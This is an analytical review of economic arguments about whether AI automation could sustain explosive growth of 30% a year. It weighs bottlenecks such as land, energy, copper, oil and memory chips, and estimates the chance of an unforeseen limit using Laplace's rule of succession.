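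If the share of tasks left to people fell by 17% a year, it would drop from 19% to 3% in about ten years. A general-purpose robot could conceivably make that happen, since it would take over many tasks at once. But the calculation assumes that there are enough machines, and that they work well enough, to handle all the tasks they have already taken over. Otherwise those tasks would become the bottlenecks. Manufacturers would have to build the robots at that pace, not only design them.

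Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more to the structure of the model than to the speed. The model puts all ideas into a single stock that improves machines at every task, but Coey argues that firms would in practice direct research at the tasks holding them back. The model also does not treat AI research separately, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI. This is a serious gap, because the returns to research that Davidson reports for chips and machine-learning software are more than ten times the average that Jones and Tonetti apply to everything.

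Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a separate kind of labour, with its own investment. This would directly address the slow growth of human labour. But the model already lets machines replace people completely within each automated task, so digital workers would change the results only if they could do tasks that the simulations reserve for people. Here Coey and Bayesian Investor make the same point, that AI may be general enough to break the pattern of machines taking over a few tasks at a time.

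Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Until someone builds them, the simulations are the best available extrapolation of past automation. The objections are reasons to expect a faster path, but they don't establish how much faster.

### From human tasks to other inputs

Bayesian Investor says that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. This is true of human labour, because if machines can do every task, it makes no difference how badly the economy once needed people. But he also expects weak links to remain after 2030, and thinks they will be more like limits on energy. If one of those inputs is hard to replace, the σ between it and everything else will still matter.

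Estimates of substitution between capital and labour are a weak guide to how easily other inputs could replace an unknown bottleneck. They measure how firms respond when wages rise relative to the cost of machines, and both inputs have been plentiful throughout. None covers a case where the scarce input was helium, a particular mineral, or the time an experiment takes. The elasticity of substitution for such an input could be much higher than these estimates if it has close substitutes, or it could be close to zero.

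The limit on output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. If a fixed input earns 5% of today's income, Davidson's value of 2/3 limits output to 400 times its present level. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 limits it to 3.6 times, so 30% annual growth can last no more than five years.

People are also an unusually flexible bottleneck, because when machines take over a task, the people who did it can help with the tasks that remain. In the simulations where people always do 3% of the tasks, income per person could therefore still rise about eighteenfold before further growth depended on people getting better at their work. That would be enough for ten years of growth at 30% a year, if automation were fast enough. Land can move between uses too, though less freely. But automating other tasks doesn't free up any more of a rare metal that goes into only one kind of component. The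 history of automation may therefore understate how much a specialised input would limit growth if it were the bottleneck.

However, human labour was an unusually hard bottleneck to relax. Investment could not increase it, and Jones and Tonetti assume that people get only 0.5% better at a given task each year. Firms can search for most other inputs, manufacture them or learn to use them more efficiently, and AI researchers could work on all three. We can't tell from past automation which effect is larger, because the slow-growing input was always human labour.

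### Signs in the national accounts

If machines were close to removing the last human weak links, capital's share of income should be rising. After half a century with little change, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's data. In their simulations, the share climbs towards 100% alongside explosive growth, but if it falls towards zero, some human tasks will always remain.

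Other figures do not suggest an acceleration. By the ChatGPT-based measure, the rate at which machines take over human tasks has slowed slightly since 2000. US income per person stayed on its trend of 2% annual growth through electrification, computers and the internet. Charles Jones thinks AI may just be the next great invention needed to keep growth at 2%, although he also thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate.

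Economists' forecasts for the next decade are also modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7 points. Even the higher estimate is tiny compared with what 30% growth would require.

A rising capital share could mean either that machines are replacing people or that some other input is becoming the new bottleneck. The accounts divide income only between labour and capital, so payments for land or any other scarce input that is not labour appear as capital income.

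## Land, energy, materials and time as candidate limits

The national accounts do not show payments for scarce inputs separately, so researchers have looked for possible limits one input at a time. Erdil and Besiroglu think land, energy and physical capital are the most likely to hold back an automated economy. Others add metals, chips and the time experiments take. None of these clearly rules out growth of 30% a year, but several could end it within a decade or two. Researchers know much less about how fast suppliers could expand these inputs than about how much of each exists.

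### Land and energy

People have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the built-up area could grow about a hundredfold. The ratio of the two areas is about 67, counting farms and forests as available for building. But a hundredfold is a fair round figure, because habitable land excludes deserts, where factories and solar panels can operate, and taller buildings fit more production onto the same ground.

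Their paper gives two figures for how much human energy use could grow, which differ by about a factor of ten. One passage compares 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight with 4 × 10^13 watts of human energy use, which allows a thousandfold increase. Another puts human use at about 0.01% of the incoming energy, which allows a ten-thousandfold increase. The second figure is nearly right. Sunlight arrives at about 1,360 watts per square metre, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts over the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, and people use roughly 600 exajoules of energy a year, or 2 × 10^13 watts. The thousandfold figure is too low because it uses about a quarter of the actual sunlight and about twice the actual consumption.

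The usable amount is far smaller than either figure suggests. About half of the sunlight reaches the ground, less than a third of that falls on land, and ordinary solar panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity. Panels on all the world's land would supply about 250 times present energy use, so a hundredfold increase in energy use would require covering about 40% of the land. An electrified economy would need less, because electric motors waste less energy than engines. But solar power on that scale would still compete with other uses of land. Erdil and Besiroglu treat land and energy as separate limits.

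Nuclear plants need much less land, but they release heat that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface. At a hundred times today's energy use, that heat would average about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

If land and energy use rose in step with output and could increase a hundredfold, growth could be explosive by either the one-year or the ten-year definition, but for less than eighteen years. Erdil and Besiroglu say that these limits permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes twenty years or less. Twenty years is slightly too long, because a hundredfold increase spread evenly over that period is only 26% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive.

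At 30% annual growth, each further tenfold expansion in resource use lasts less than nine years, so the discrepancy between the two energy figures hardly affects the conclusion. Efficiency gains extend growth only modestly unless they are very fast. If the economy got 5% more output from its land and energy every year, a hundredfold expansion in their use would sustain 30% growth for about 22 years.

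It is less certain whether energy suppliers could keep up. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) models the switch from today's economy to an automated one. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's study. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years, an average of 19% growth a year, and doubles again in two more, an average of 41%. If output needed electricity in fixed proportion, the economy could not sustain growth of 30% a year before the second doubling.

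Those times may also be too short, because Binder's model has a planner who directs every industry's output towards the goal, while real utilities have to wait for permits, grid connections and customers. However, Epoch AI reports that the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year. Suppliers have been able to meet that growth partly because AI still uses only a few per cent of US electricity. Starting from 3%, five more doublings would raise AI's use to nearly all the power the country generates now.

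### How fast factories could copy themselves

Investment can expand the stock of factories and machines, so physical capital limits growth only if building takes too long. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. Explosive growth would be twice as fast as that peak. AI could help with the building, but the world as a whole could not import its materials as China did.

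*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) directly estimates how fast an automated industry could reproduce itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This assumes that workers become twice as productive, organisations are three times better run, and twice as many people do manual jobs. These are rough judgements, so the tenfold figure is rough too. Robots would then take over the physical work, and with current technology the whole system of factories and robots could copy itself about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

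Binder reaches a similar rate from much more detailed data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). US government input-output tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment each one holds. Binder used these tables to calculate how fast an economy could expand if it concentrated on the industries most useful for building more industry. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. The calculation assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, apart from the robots and computers that replace workers.

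The table shows annual growth in physical output. Each row also includes the costs from the rows above it. The right-hand column shows growth if plants run day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Cost included | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None, with labour free | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computing | 75% | 120% |
| Twice as much capital for mining, oil and gas | 67% | 101% |
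| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 57% | 80% |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 26% | 38% |

Once people consume part of what the economy produces, growth is close to the explosive threshold, and with present working hours it falls below it. Binder expects competition between firms and between countries to push reinvestment higher than the last row assumes. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the shortest doubling time at four to eight months if the economy used cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods from any period since 1947.

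However, the table includes only a small allowance for replacing fossil fuels. Binder calculated separately that an economy running on solar panels and batteries could grow by at most 57% a year, assuming plants worked day and night and there were no delays and no consumption. With consumption at the rate in the table's last row, the maximum falls to about 26%. The calculation includes four hours of battery storage, which a reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* called "not nearly enough" for reliable power. So with today's technology, a solar-powered economy could grow at most slightly faster than 30% a year.

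Ordinary construction delays matter less than one might expect. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time before production starts. Even if every building tied up capital for two full years, Binder's maximum growth rate would still be about 60% a year before accounting for consumption.

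None of these rates is a forecast of GWP. Binder measures physical output because prices would change so much that converting it into GDP could mislead. If machines made goods extremely cheap while some services stayed expensive, the number of factories could double every year even as measured GWP grew much more slowly.

The calculation is a good answer to the sceptical argument that hard-to-replace inputs would prevent explosive growth. It assumes that industries need their inputs in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero), and growth is still very fast as long as industry can make more of every input. But the tables list only things that industries produce. Ore in the ground and empty land enter only through adjustments to mining costs. Binder therefore shows how fast an economy could grow if every important input could be accumulated, but cannot test whether they all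 can be.

### Metals and oil

Binder also examined the main industrial materials individually, to see what would happen if the economy grew tenfold and its demand for them rose in proportion:

| Material | Obstacle | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | Poorer ore, needing at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne | None needed |
| Copper | Ore so poor that energy costs are close to jumping a hundredfold or more | Aluminium wiring |
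| Nickel | Poorer ore, needing up to four times as much capital per tonne | Nodules on the deep-sea floor |
| Cobalt | Comes almost entirely as a by-product of copper and nickel | Cobalt-free batteries, already common |
| Dysprosium, for heat-resistant magnets | Each tonne requires mining 50–100 tonnes of rare earths | Much weaker magnets, or motors without rare earths |
| Oil | Largely gone after fourfold growth | Electricity, or fuel made from coal and gas |

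Copper would be the tightest limit among the metals if nothing could replace it. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings and equipment. Ten times as much equipment would need about eight billion tonnes. Estimates of the copper left in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, range from five to six billion tonnes. At 30% annual growth, the copper would run out in about eight years, less than half the time that land and energy allow.

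Yet Binder treats copper as a minor problem, because aluminium can replace it in most uses. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. The metal makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, but smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours, so replacing copper adds to the demand for electricity.

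Binder estimates that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals would lower the maximum growth rate only slightly, from about 120% a year to 116%, because mining is only about 1% of output. Increases in the cost of extracting fuel would matter much more. If all mining and drilling, including for oil and gas, needed ten times as much capital, the maximum would fall to 38%. If they needed twenty times as much, it would fall to 18%.

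At 30% growth, the oil would run out in little more than five years. Another comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that a tenfold economy is impossible under any assumption about oil, unless producers make oil from natural gas or coal. Companies already do this commercially, but burning coal on such a scale would be disastrous for the climate. The likelier response is electrification, which would mean the slower growth of the solar-powered economy.

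These estimates cover the cost of extraction but not the time needed to open a mine. More than a decade often passes between finding a deposit and producing metal, so Binder's six-month delay for buildings is far too short for mines. If metal mines tied up capital for ten years before producing anything, the same method would cut the maximum growth rate from about 120% to around 50%. That is still explosive, but with consumption at the rate in the first table, the maximum would fall below 30%.

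Ten years is a pessimistic estimate of the wait, because mining companies spend most of the money near the end of development, and existing mines can expand sooner than new ones can open. Automated exploration might also shorten it. But companies would have to start developing mines for an economy many times larger than the one at the time, and if they hesitated for a few years at the start, the delay would be hard to make up later.

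### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips are a current example of a cheap input that AI demand has made scarce. Phones, computers and data centres all need them. The market researcher IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the fewest since 2012. It expects the average phone price to reach $682.

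In August the forecast for 2026 had been slightly worse. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) also forecasts that the average price will rise 27.6% that year, to $581. Together, the forecasts imply that people will buy a quarter fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025 and pay about 50% more for each, so total spending on phones would rise by about an eighth. Growth models predict this pattern for an essential input, whose share of spending rises as it gets scarcer. But part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap models disappearing, so the price of a given phone has risen by less.

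Manufacturers can build more memory factories, but not quickly. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC expects no relief from the memory shortage until late 2028. So even an input that can be accumulated can hold back its users for several years. Memory became scarce while the world economy was growing at about 3%, because one part of the economy was growing much faster.

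So far the memory shortage has hurt buyers of phones and PCs more than AI companies, which could outbid them. It is therefore a mild test of the forecast of explosive growth. An industry that uses half of all memory can double its use only once more by taking the other half. After that, it can grow only as fast as total supply grows or engineers learn to use less memory. If the whole economy were growing at 30%, there would be no slower-growing industry to take chips from.

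### Experiments that take time

Benjamin Jones argues that scientific progress needs new facts as well as theories, because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations. If an AI system needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its ideas in physics, it would have to wait years for the result. An economy growing 30% a year would nearly quadruple during a five-year experiment.

AI could also produce far more ideas that need testing. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AI agents may soon propose hypotheses and design experiments, and the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check all the resulting ideas. If AI speeds up these early stages much more than testing, testing becomes the bottleneck.

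A backlog of untested ideas grows whenever people produce ideas faster than they test them, even if they also test more than before, so a growing backlog would not by itself mean slow progress. Better ideas would make each test more useful, and laboratories can run independent experiments at the same time. Simulation can replace some experiments, and in mathematics a computer can check a proof without any experiment. Progress is harder to speed up when each experiment depends on the last, or when the process under study is slow, such as ageing.

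Slow experiments also affect only part of the case for explosive growth. In Binder's model, the economy doubles every year or so without any research, just by building more of the machines that exist when automation arrives. Slow experiments could not stop that growth, but they would matter once the economy began to run short of land, copper or energy, because further growth would then depend on new technology. They are therefore more likely to shorten a period of explosive growth than to prevent it from starting.

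### Regulation and human adjustment

People might also choose to prevent explosive growth, or fail to organise for it. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block it, which on their scale means a 10% to 33% probability. They expect the rewards to be too large for worldwide restraint to last. Their historical example is England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out for decades, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

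That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from people who want it. Jones is more concerned about countries that do not let it in. Most people live in countries that have not managed to use existing technology, and their consumption is commonly a twentieth to a fifth of that in the richest economies. Owners and workers whose assets and skills lose their value have good reason to resist, and growth of 30% would make far more assets and skills obsolete each year than governments have ever had to deal with.

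Binder answers that one permissive country would be enough, because production would move there. If a country with 1% of world output doubled its production every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, GWP growth would pass 30% in the seventh year. By then that country would account for about half of world output. But it would need a great deal of ore and energy, some of it from countries that had rejected the technology for themselves.

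Even welcome technology takes time to spread. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* cites Waymo, which basically has working driverless cars but will need years to expand until most taxis are driverless. Binder considers such delays unimportant because they would postpone an explosion without stopping it. This is fair if a delay happens once, before growth begins. But if every new generation of products needs several years of adjustment, the delays would lower the growth rate itself. Jones gives travel as an example. The move from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and an equally large improvement would require all of that again.

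Davidson replied to Jones that incomes could rise enormously without such upheaval. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average output per person is about $10,000. If everyone reached that level of consumption over 18 years, income per person would grow by 30% a year, using products that already exist. Davidson's further claim that this would need little new infrastructure is hard to accept. The rich live in large houses and fly often, and extending this to everyone would use up nearly all of the hundredfold expansion that Erdil and Besiroglu found land could support. The argument is more convincing for services such as tutoring and medical advice, which need little space or metal.

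### Inputs missing from the list

A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview about Binder's calculations, thinks they show that an industrial explosion is possible but that Binder has "very little" to say about how likely one is. This is a fair judgement of most of the evidence on physical limits, which establishes that there is enough land, sunlight and iron for an economy many times larger, but not that suppliers could provide 30% more every year. To judge that, one would want to know how fast each industry has ever expanded when customers would pay almost anything, and few of the estimates use that kind of evidence.

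Researchers also tend to rule out each candidate limit separately, but the way around one limit often depends on another input. Solar panels can replace oil but need land, and aluminium can replace copper but takes electricity to produce. Engineers who want to use less land or electricity may have to wait for experiments. An economy could therefore have a solution to each shortage but be unable to use them all at once.

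Input-output tables are a better safeguard against forgotten inputs than a list, because they cover everything that industries buy from one another, including inputs nobody suspects are scarce. But they group products together, so a specialised machine that only one company can make disappears into the average for its industry. Dividing the economy into more industries does not necessarily lower the growth estimate. Binder's maximum US growth rate was 72% with 45 industries and 84% with 398. Both estimates are based on what inputs cost at today's scale, though, and it can be very hard to produce much more of a cheap input. The tables also leave out anything that firms don't pay for, such as a stable climate.

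The named candidates are also not a random sample of inputs, because researchers choose ones they can measure. Those tend to have large markets where engineers have long looked for substitutes, as they have for copper. An unexamined input could be just as easy to replace, but people may have had no reason to try. Erdil and Besiroglu's failure to find a decisive limit in land, energy or capital is therefore only weak evidence about other inputs. Their 2023 review does not mention a shortage of memory chips, and the same kind of check would probably have found no decisive limit there, since chips take little land and investors can always build another factory.

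## Estimating the chance of a bottleneck nobody has named

Researchers can estimate the chance of an unknown bottleneck from how often growth has run into a new one of any kind, even though they cannot examine the unknown bottleneck itself. Erdil and Besiroglu did this in one paragraph of their 2023 review and got 40%. They based that figure on one historical event, and other reasonable ways of counting give answers between 25% and 75%.

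### One bottleneck in 1.5 orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. By Erdil and Besiroglu's count, the growth rate of the world economy has risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era. That is roughly 32-fold, or from about 0.1% a year to 3%. One new bottleneck appeared in that time, when higher output stopped leading to a larger population. Growth of 30% a year would take one more order of magnitude, and they put the chance of another bottleneck before then at

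1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

The formula is a version of Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating a probability from a short record. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives the original form. If something has happened on all n occasions so far, the chance that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it has happened three times out of three, the chance is 80%. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a short record never leads to certainty.

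Laplace's rule needs separate trials, and a continuous process has none. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If it counts as ten trials of a year each, the chance is 11/21, or about 52%. The answer should not depend on how the decade is divided, because the evidence is the same.

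They solve this by estimating a rate. Events arrive at random at an unknown constant rate λ, and before looking at the evidence they weight each possible rate in proportion to 1/λ, which treats all units of measurement alike. After S events in a period T, the chance of no event in a further period t is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

For growth, S is 1, T is 1.5 (the past acceleration in orders of magnitude) and t is 1 (the next order of magnitude), so the chance of no new bottleneck is 60%. Counting in doublings would give the same result, because T would be about 5 and t about 3.3, and only the ratio of t to T matters.

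The formula also gives a 26% chance that a bottleneck appears before growth reaches 10% a year, and a 14% chance that one appears as growth rises from 10% to 30%.

### Acceleration, years or size

Erdil and Besiroglu measure the historical record by how much growth accelerated rather than by how many years passed. If they had counted years, one bottleneck in ten thousand years would imply only a 0.3% chance of one in the next thirty. But for most of that time the economy grew so slowly that it could hardly have outgrown any of its inputs. Under their measure, the steady growth since 1880 adds nothing to the record, because without further acceleration no other input came under strain.

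The rule gives the same answer in any unit, but it doesn't determine which quantity to measure. Whether a limit such as land binds depends more on the size of the economy than on its growth rate, which is a reason to measure size. On Kremer's figures, world population rose about 400-fold, or 2.6 orders of magnitude, between 10,000 BC and 1900, and output must have risen at least as much. A decade of 30% annual growth would add another 1.1 orders of magnitude, so the chance of a new bottleneck in that decade would be about 30%. If growth had to build up through increasing returns alone, which takes a ten-thousandfold expansion, the chance would be about 61%.

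Benjamin Jones objects to counting in ratios. Ancient growth was close to zero and nobody knows how close, so the ratio between modern and ancient growth could be almost anything. He thinks history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Counted that way, one bottleneck appeared in the first 3 points and growth must rise by another 27, so Sevilla and Erdil's rule would give a 90% chance of another bottleneck. This figure deserves little trust, because they warn against using the rule when the forecast covers a much larger range than the historical record.

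Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient figures, but replied that counting in percentage points would have led someone in 1600 to wrongly rule out modern growth. To stop people choosing absurdly low ancient rates, he suggested using only rates that societies sustained while output doubled several times. This is a fair defence of ratios, although it leaves a wide choice of starting points.

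### Counting the events

The table shows how the estimate changes with the ancient growth rate and the number of past bottlenecks.

| Ancient growth rate | Orders of magnitude up to 3% | Chance of another, after one bottleneck | Chance of another, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 40% | 64% |
| 0.03% | 2 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.003% | 3 | 25% | 44% |

Each row has some support. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu described past acceleration as "maybe an order of magnitude" followed by a halt, which fits the first row better than the 40% in his own review. The data Davidson uses, in which growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, fit the third row. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu also counted the faster growth that followed the invention of farming. Kremer estimates that population grew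 0.0045% a year before 5000 BC, so including that period brings past acceleration close to three orders of magnitude.

A longer record lowers the estimate only if it contains no additional bottlenecks. Land may have held growth back until the Industrial Revolution, and counting it as well as labour raises the figure in the last row from 25% to 44%.

Some accelerations also stalled and later resumed, as population growth did in the first millennium AD. If a shortage of some input caused that slowdown, it would be a third bottleneck, and the last row would rise to 58%. But war or disease could explain it just as well. Including temporary stalls makes bottlenecks look more common but less serious, since the economy eventually got past them. Anyone who counts these stalls should also allow for the next bottleneck being temporary.

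Even the population bottleneck is an odd precedent. It arose because families chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, not because the economy outgrew their ability to have them. A metal shortage that began when growth reached 15% would be a very different event, so the frequency of one kind of bottleneck may be poor evidence for the frequency of the other. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. An estimate depends on which past events count as similar, and that choice can seldom be made from the data alone.

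The estimate also depends on which version of the rule is used. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the exponent S only when the record starts with the first event. When someone has fixed the period independently, they recommend S + 1, as if one more event had occurred. Erdil and Besiroglu's record starts with agriculture, not a bottleneck, so their answer should be 64% by that advice. However, Sevilla and Erdil say that the extra event makes forecasts aggressive, and their derivation gives 40% without it.

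Sevilla and Erdil also recommend an exponent of 1 for a record with no events. Someone who denies that the end of population growth was a bottleneck therefore also gets 40%, even though the estimate appears to depend on that single historical case.

The forum post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that Laplace's rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50% chance in the first trial. The post recommends starting from a lower probability, based on comparable cases or common sense. Sevilla and Erdil agree that background knowledge should replace their rule when it is available. This objection is mainly a reason to distrust the versions of the rule that add an imaginary event, including the one that gives 64%.

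The rate is almost unknown because there has been only one real event. On Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that it lies between one bottleneck per 29 orders of magnitude and two per order of magnitude. The chance of a bottleneck before 30% growth would be about 3% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher rate. The 40% is an average over all the possible rates. It is reasonable to use when nothing better is available, but a modest amount of other evidence should change it.

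### Why Erdil and Besiroglu go lower

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves call the 40% figure naive. After looking at particular inputs, they judge it unlikely (10% to 33%) that a bottleneck would block explosive growth. Their reasons apply better to bottlenecks people have named than to unknown ones.

Measured returns to scale are the most relevant evidence about unnamed limits. Studies of today's economy suggest that doubling capital and labour comes close to doubling output, so returns are well above the threshold of 0.68. If production already depended heavily on some overlooked input, doubling only capital and labour would raise output much less. The measurements are therefore evidence against any important bottleneck that already limits production, whether or not anyone has identified it.

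Estimates of returns to scale are much weaker evidence about an input that is plentiful now but would become scarce later. Samuel Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that we have no good reason to expect today's returns to scale to persist so far outside the data. Estimates from single firms or industries are weaker still, because a firm can double its use of an ore by outbidding other buyers, which the whole economy cannot do.

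Land and energy still have room to expand, which is a reason to worry less about them as bottlenecks but has almost no bearing on other possible bottlenecks.

The argument for rapid growth in digital workers is more useful. If growth jumped to 30% as soon as firms could buy cheap AI workers, it could last a year before the economy was large enough to exhaust any input, even one nobody had foreseen. But the argument doesn't help if the unnamed input limits how fast the economy can grow, for example because its supply can't grow by more than 8% a year and nothing can replace it.

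Another reason to go below 40%, which Erdil and Besiroglu do not spell out, is that the base rate covers bottlenecks of every kind, including those they went on to examine. Suppose that land, energy and physical capital accounted for half of the 40%, and that Erdil and Besiroglu's checks had ruled out all three. The chance of some other bottleneck would then be 20/80, or 25%. If those three accounted for only a quarter of the 40%, it would be 30/90, or 33%.

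The second split may be closer to the truth. An economist listing possible limits on growth in 1800 would probably have named land, but would hardly have guessed the one bottleneck that everyone counts, which is that richer families chose to have fewer children.

### Reasons to expect fewer obstacles

Davidson's main argument against a bottleneck is that people would have an enormous incentive to remove it. But strong incentives to save labour have not lifted frontier growth above about 2%. A historical base rate already reflects how hard people tried to overcome limits, so incentives justify a lower estimate of the chance of a bottleneck only if they would be stronger, or work better, than in the past.

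AI could make them work better. Davidson notes that AI workers could work much faster than humans. Research on AI itself might speed up first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. At those values, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation.

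That projection assumes that "no other bottlenecks emerged". AI could therefore remove unknown bottlenecks quickly only if it didn't meet any in its own development. The only bottlenecks in AI research that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes are shortages of human labour, computing power and data, which are all on the usual list. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The bottlenecks in that model are mostly tasks that machines can't yet do, and faster automation would not necessarily overcome other kinds, such as a shortage of some material.

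Because one willing country would be enough to start explosive growth, unforeseen political or legal obstacles are less worrying than physical shortages, which would affect all countries at once.

Davidson also cites biology as evidence that complex systems can grow very fast. Bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions, and phytoplankton can double every day. These examples show that no general law of nature forbids growth of 30% a year. But the descendants of one bacterium would outweigh the Earth in less than a day if they kept doubling every ten minutes. They soon run out of some nutrient or space, so bacteria illustrate bottlenecks at least as well as they illustrate fast growth.

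Past resource scares are another reference class. The interviewer on Hear This Idea observed that people have often predicted that a shortage of some metal would halt an industry, and that this has rarely if ever happened. Firms can find a substitute for the metal, for the component that contains it, or for the whole product, and all of these options would have to fail before growth slowed much.

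Besiroglu agreed, but thought the argument from limits was stronger for AI. Everything would be growing quickly, so the economy would reach any limit sooner and have less time to find substitutes. He said people should give the possibility of a limit some credence even if they can't identify a specific one. The record of false alarms also includes only shortages that somebody predicted, and early warning may be partly why they did so little harm.

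### Reasons to expect more

US growth stayed near 2% through electrification, computers and the internet. If each counts as a trial in which some bottleneck prevented faster growth, Laplace's original rule of succession gives an 80% chance that the same will happen with AI.

This figure is too high. The tasks that still needed people were probably the bottleneck in all three cases, so the cases count as one limit observed three times. Besiroglu answers that none of these technologies could replace human workers across the whole economy, whereas the forecast concerns AI that can.

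The examples do show that a bottleneck can be a lack of progress in part of the economy, not just a shortage of some material. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of predictions about AI, describes how slow innovation in one sector can hold back others that depend on it, which in turn hold back more. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, cites US historical data as evidence that uneven innovation has slowed overall productivity growth. A missing invention would be very hard to list as a possible bottleneck, because nobody knows yet which inventions a much larger economy will need.

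The chance of an unnamed bottleneck also depends on the number of inputs. Binder's tables divide the US economy into 398 industries. If each had a 0.1% chance of being a bottleneck, meaning that it could neither keep up with the rest nor be replaced, and these chances were independent, there would be a 33% chance of at least one bottleneck, even though no single industry would seem a serious risk. The chances are probably not independent, because how well AI systems could find substitutes would affect every industry. For a given risk per industry, this shared dependence makes it less likely that there is any bottleneck but more likely that there are several at once.

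### When the model itself is wrong

The growth model may also be wrong in ways that a count of past bottlenecks does not capture. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

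Suppose there is a 30% chance that the list of candidate limits is incomplete. Suppose also that the chance of a bottleneck that prevents explosive growth is 10% if the list is complete and 50% if it is not. The total chance of such a bottleneck is then 22%, and about two thirds of that comes from the possibility that the list is incomplete. These inputs are only illustrative. Ord and colleagues say that the probability of the event if the argument fails is usually the hardest to estimate, and here too the 50% is the hardest input to estimate.

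They developed the formula for very small risks, such as the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. They say the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%, but this assumes the argument is very unlikely to be flawed. Their examples put the chance of a flaw at around one in a thousand. A growth model applied at ten times the normal growth rate needs a far larger allowance for error. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise caution against high confidence because their forecast applies economic models outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

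Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error. They expected the bomb to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15 because they had ignored the reactions of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it yet.

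An unidentified bottleneck could be either a familiar input that economists left out because it seemed unimportant, or one that depends on science nobody knows yet. In both historical cases, though, the omitted factor made the true number larger than the estimate, so a growth model that omits something could also be too pessimistic.

Calculation errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes. Erdil and Besiroglu's review also contains errors, such as inconsistent energy figures, so an estimate based on that review alone should have a wide margin of error.

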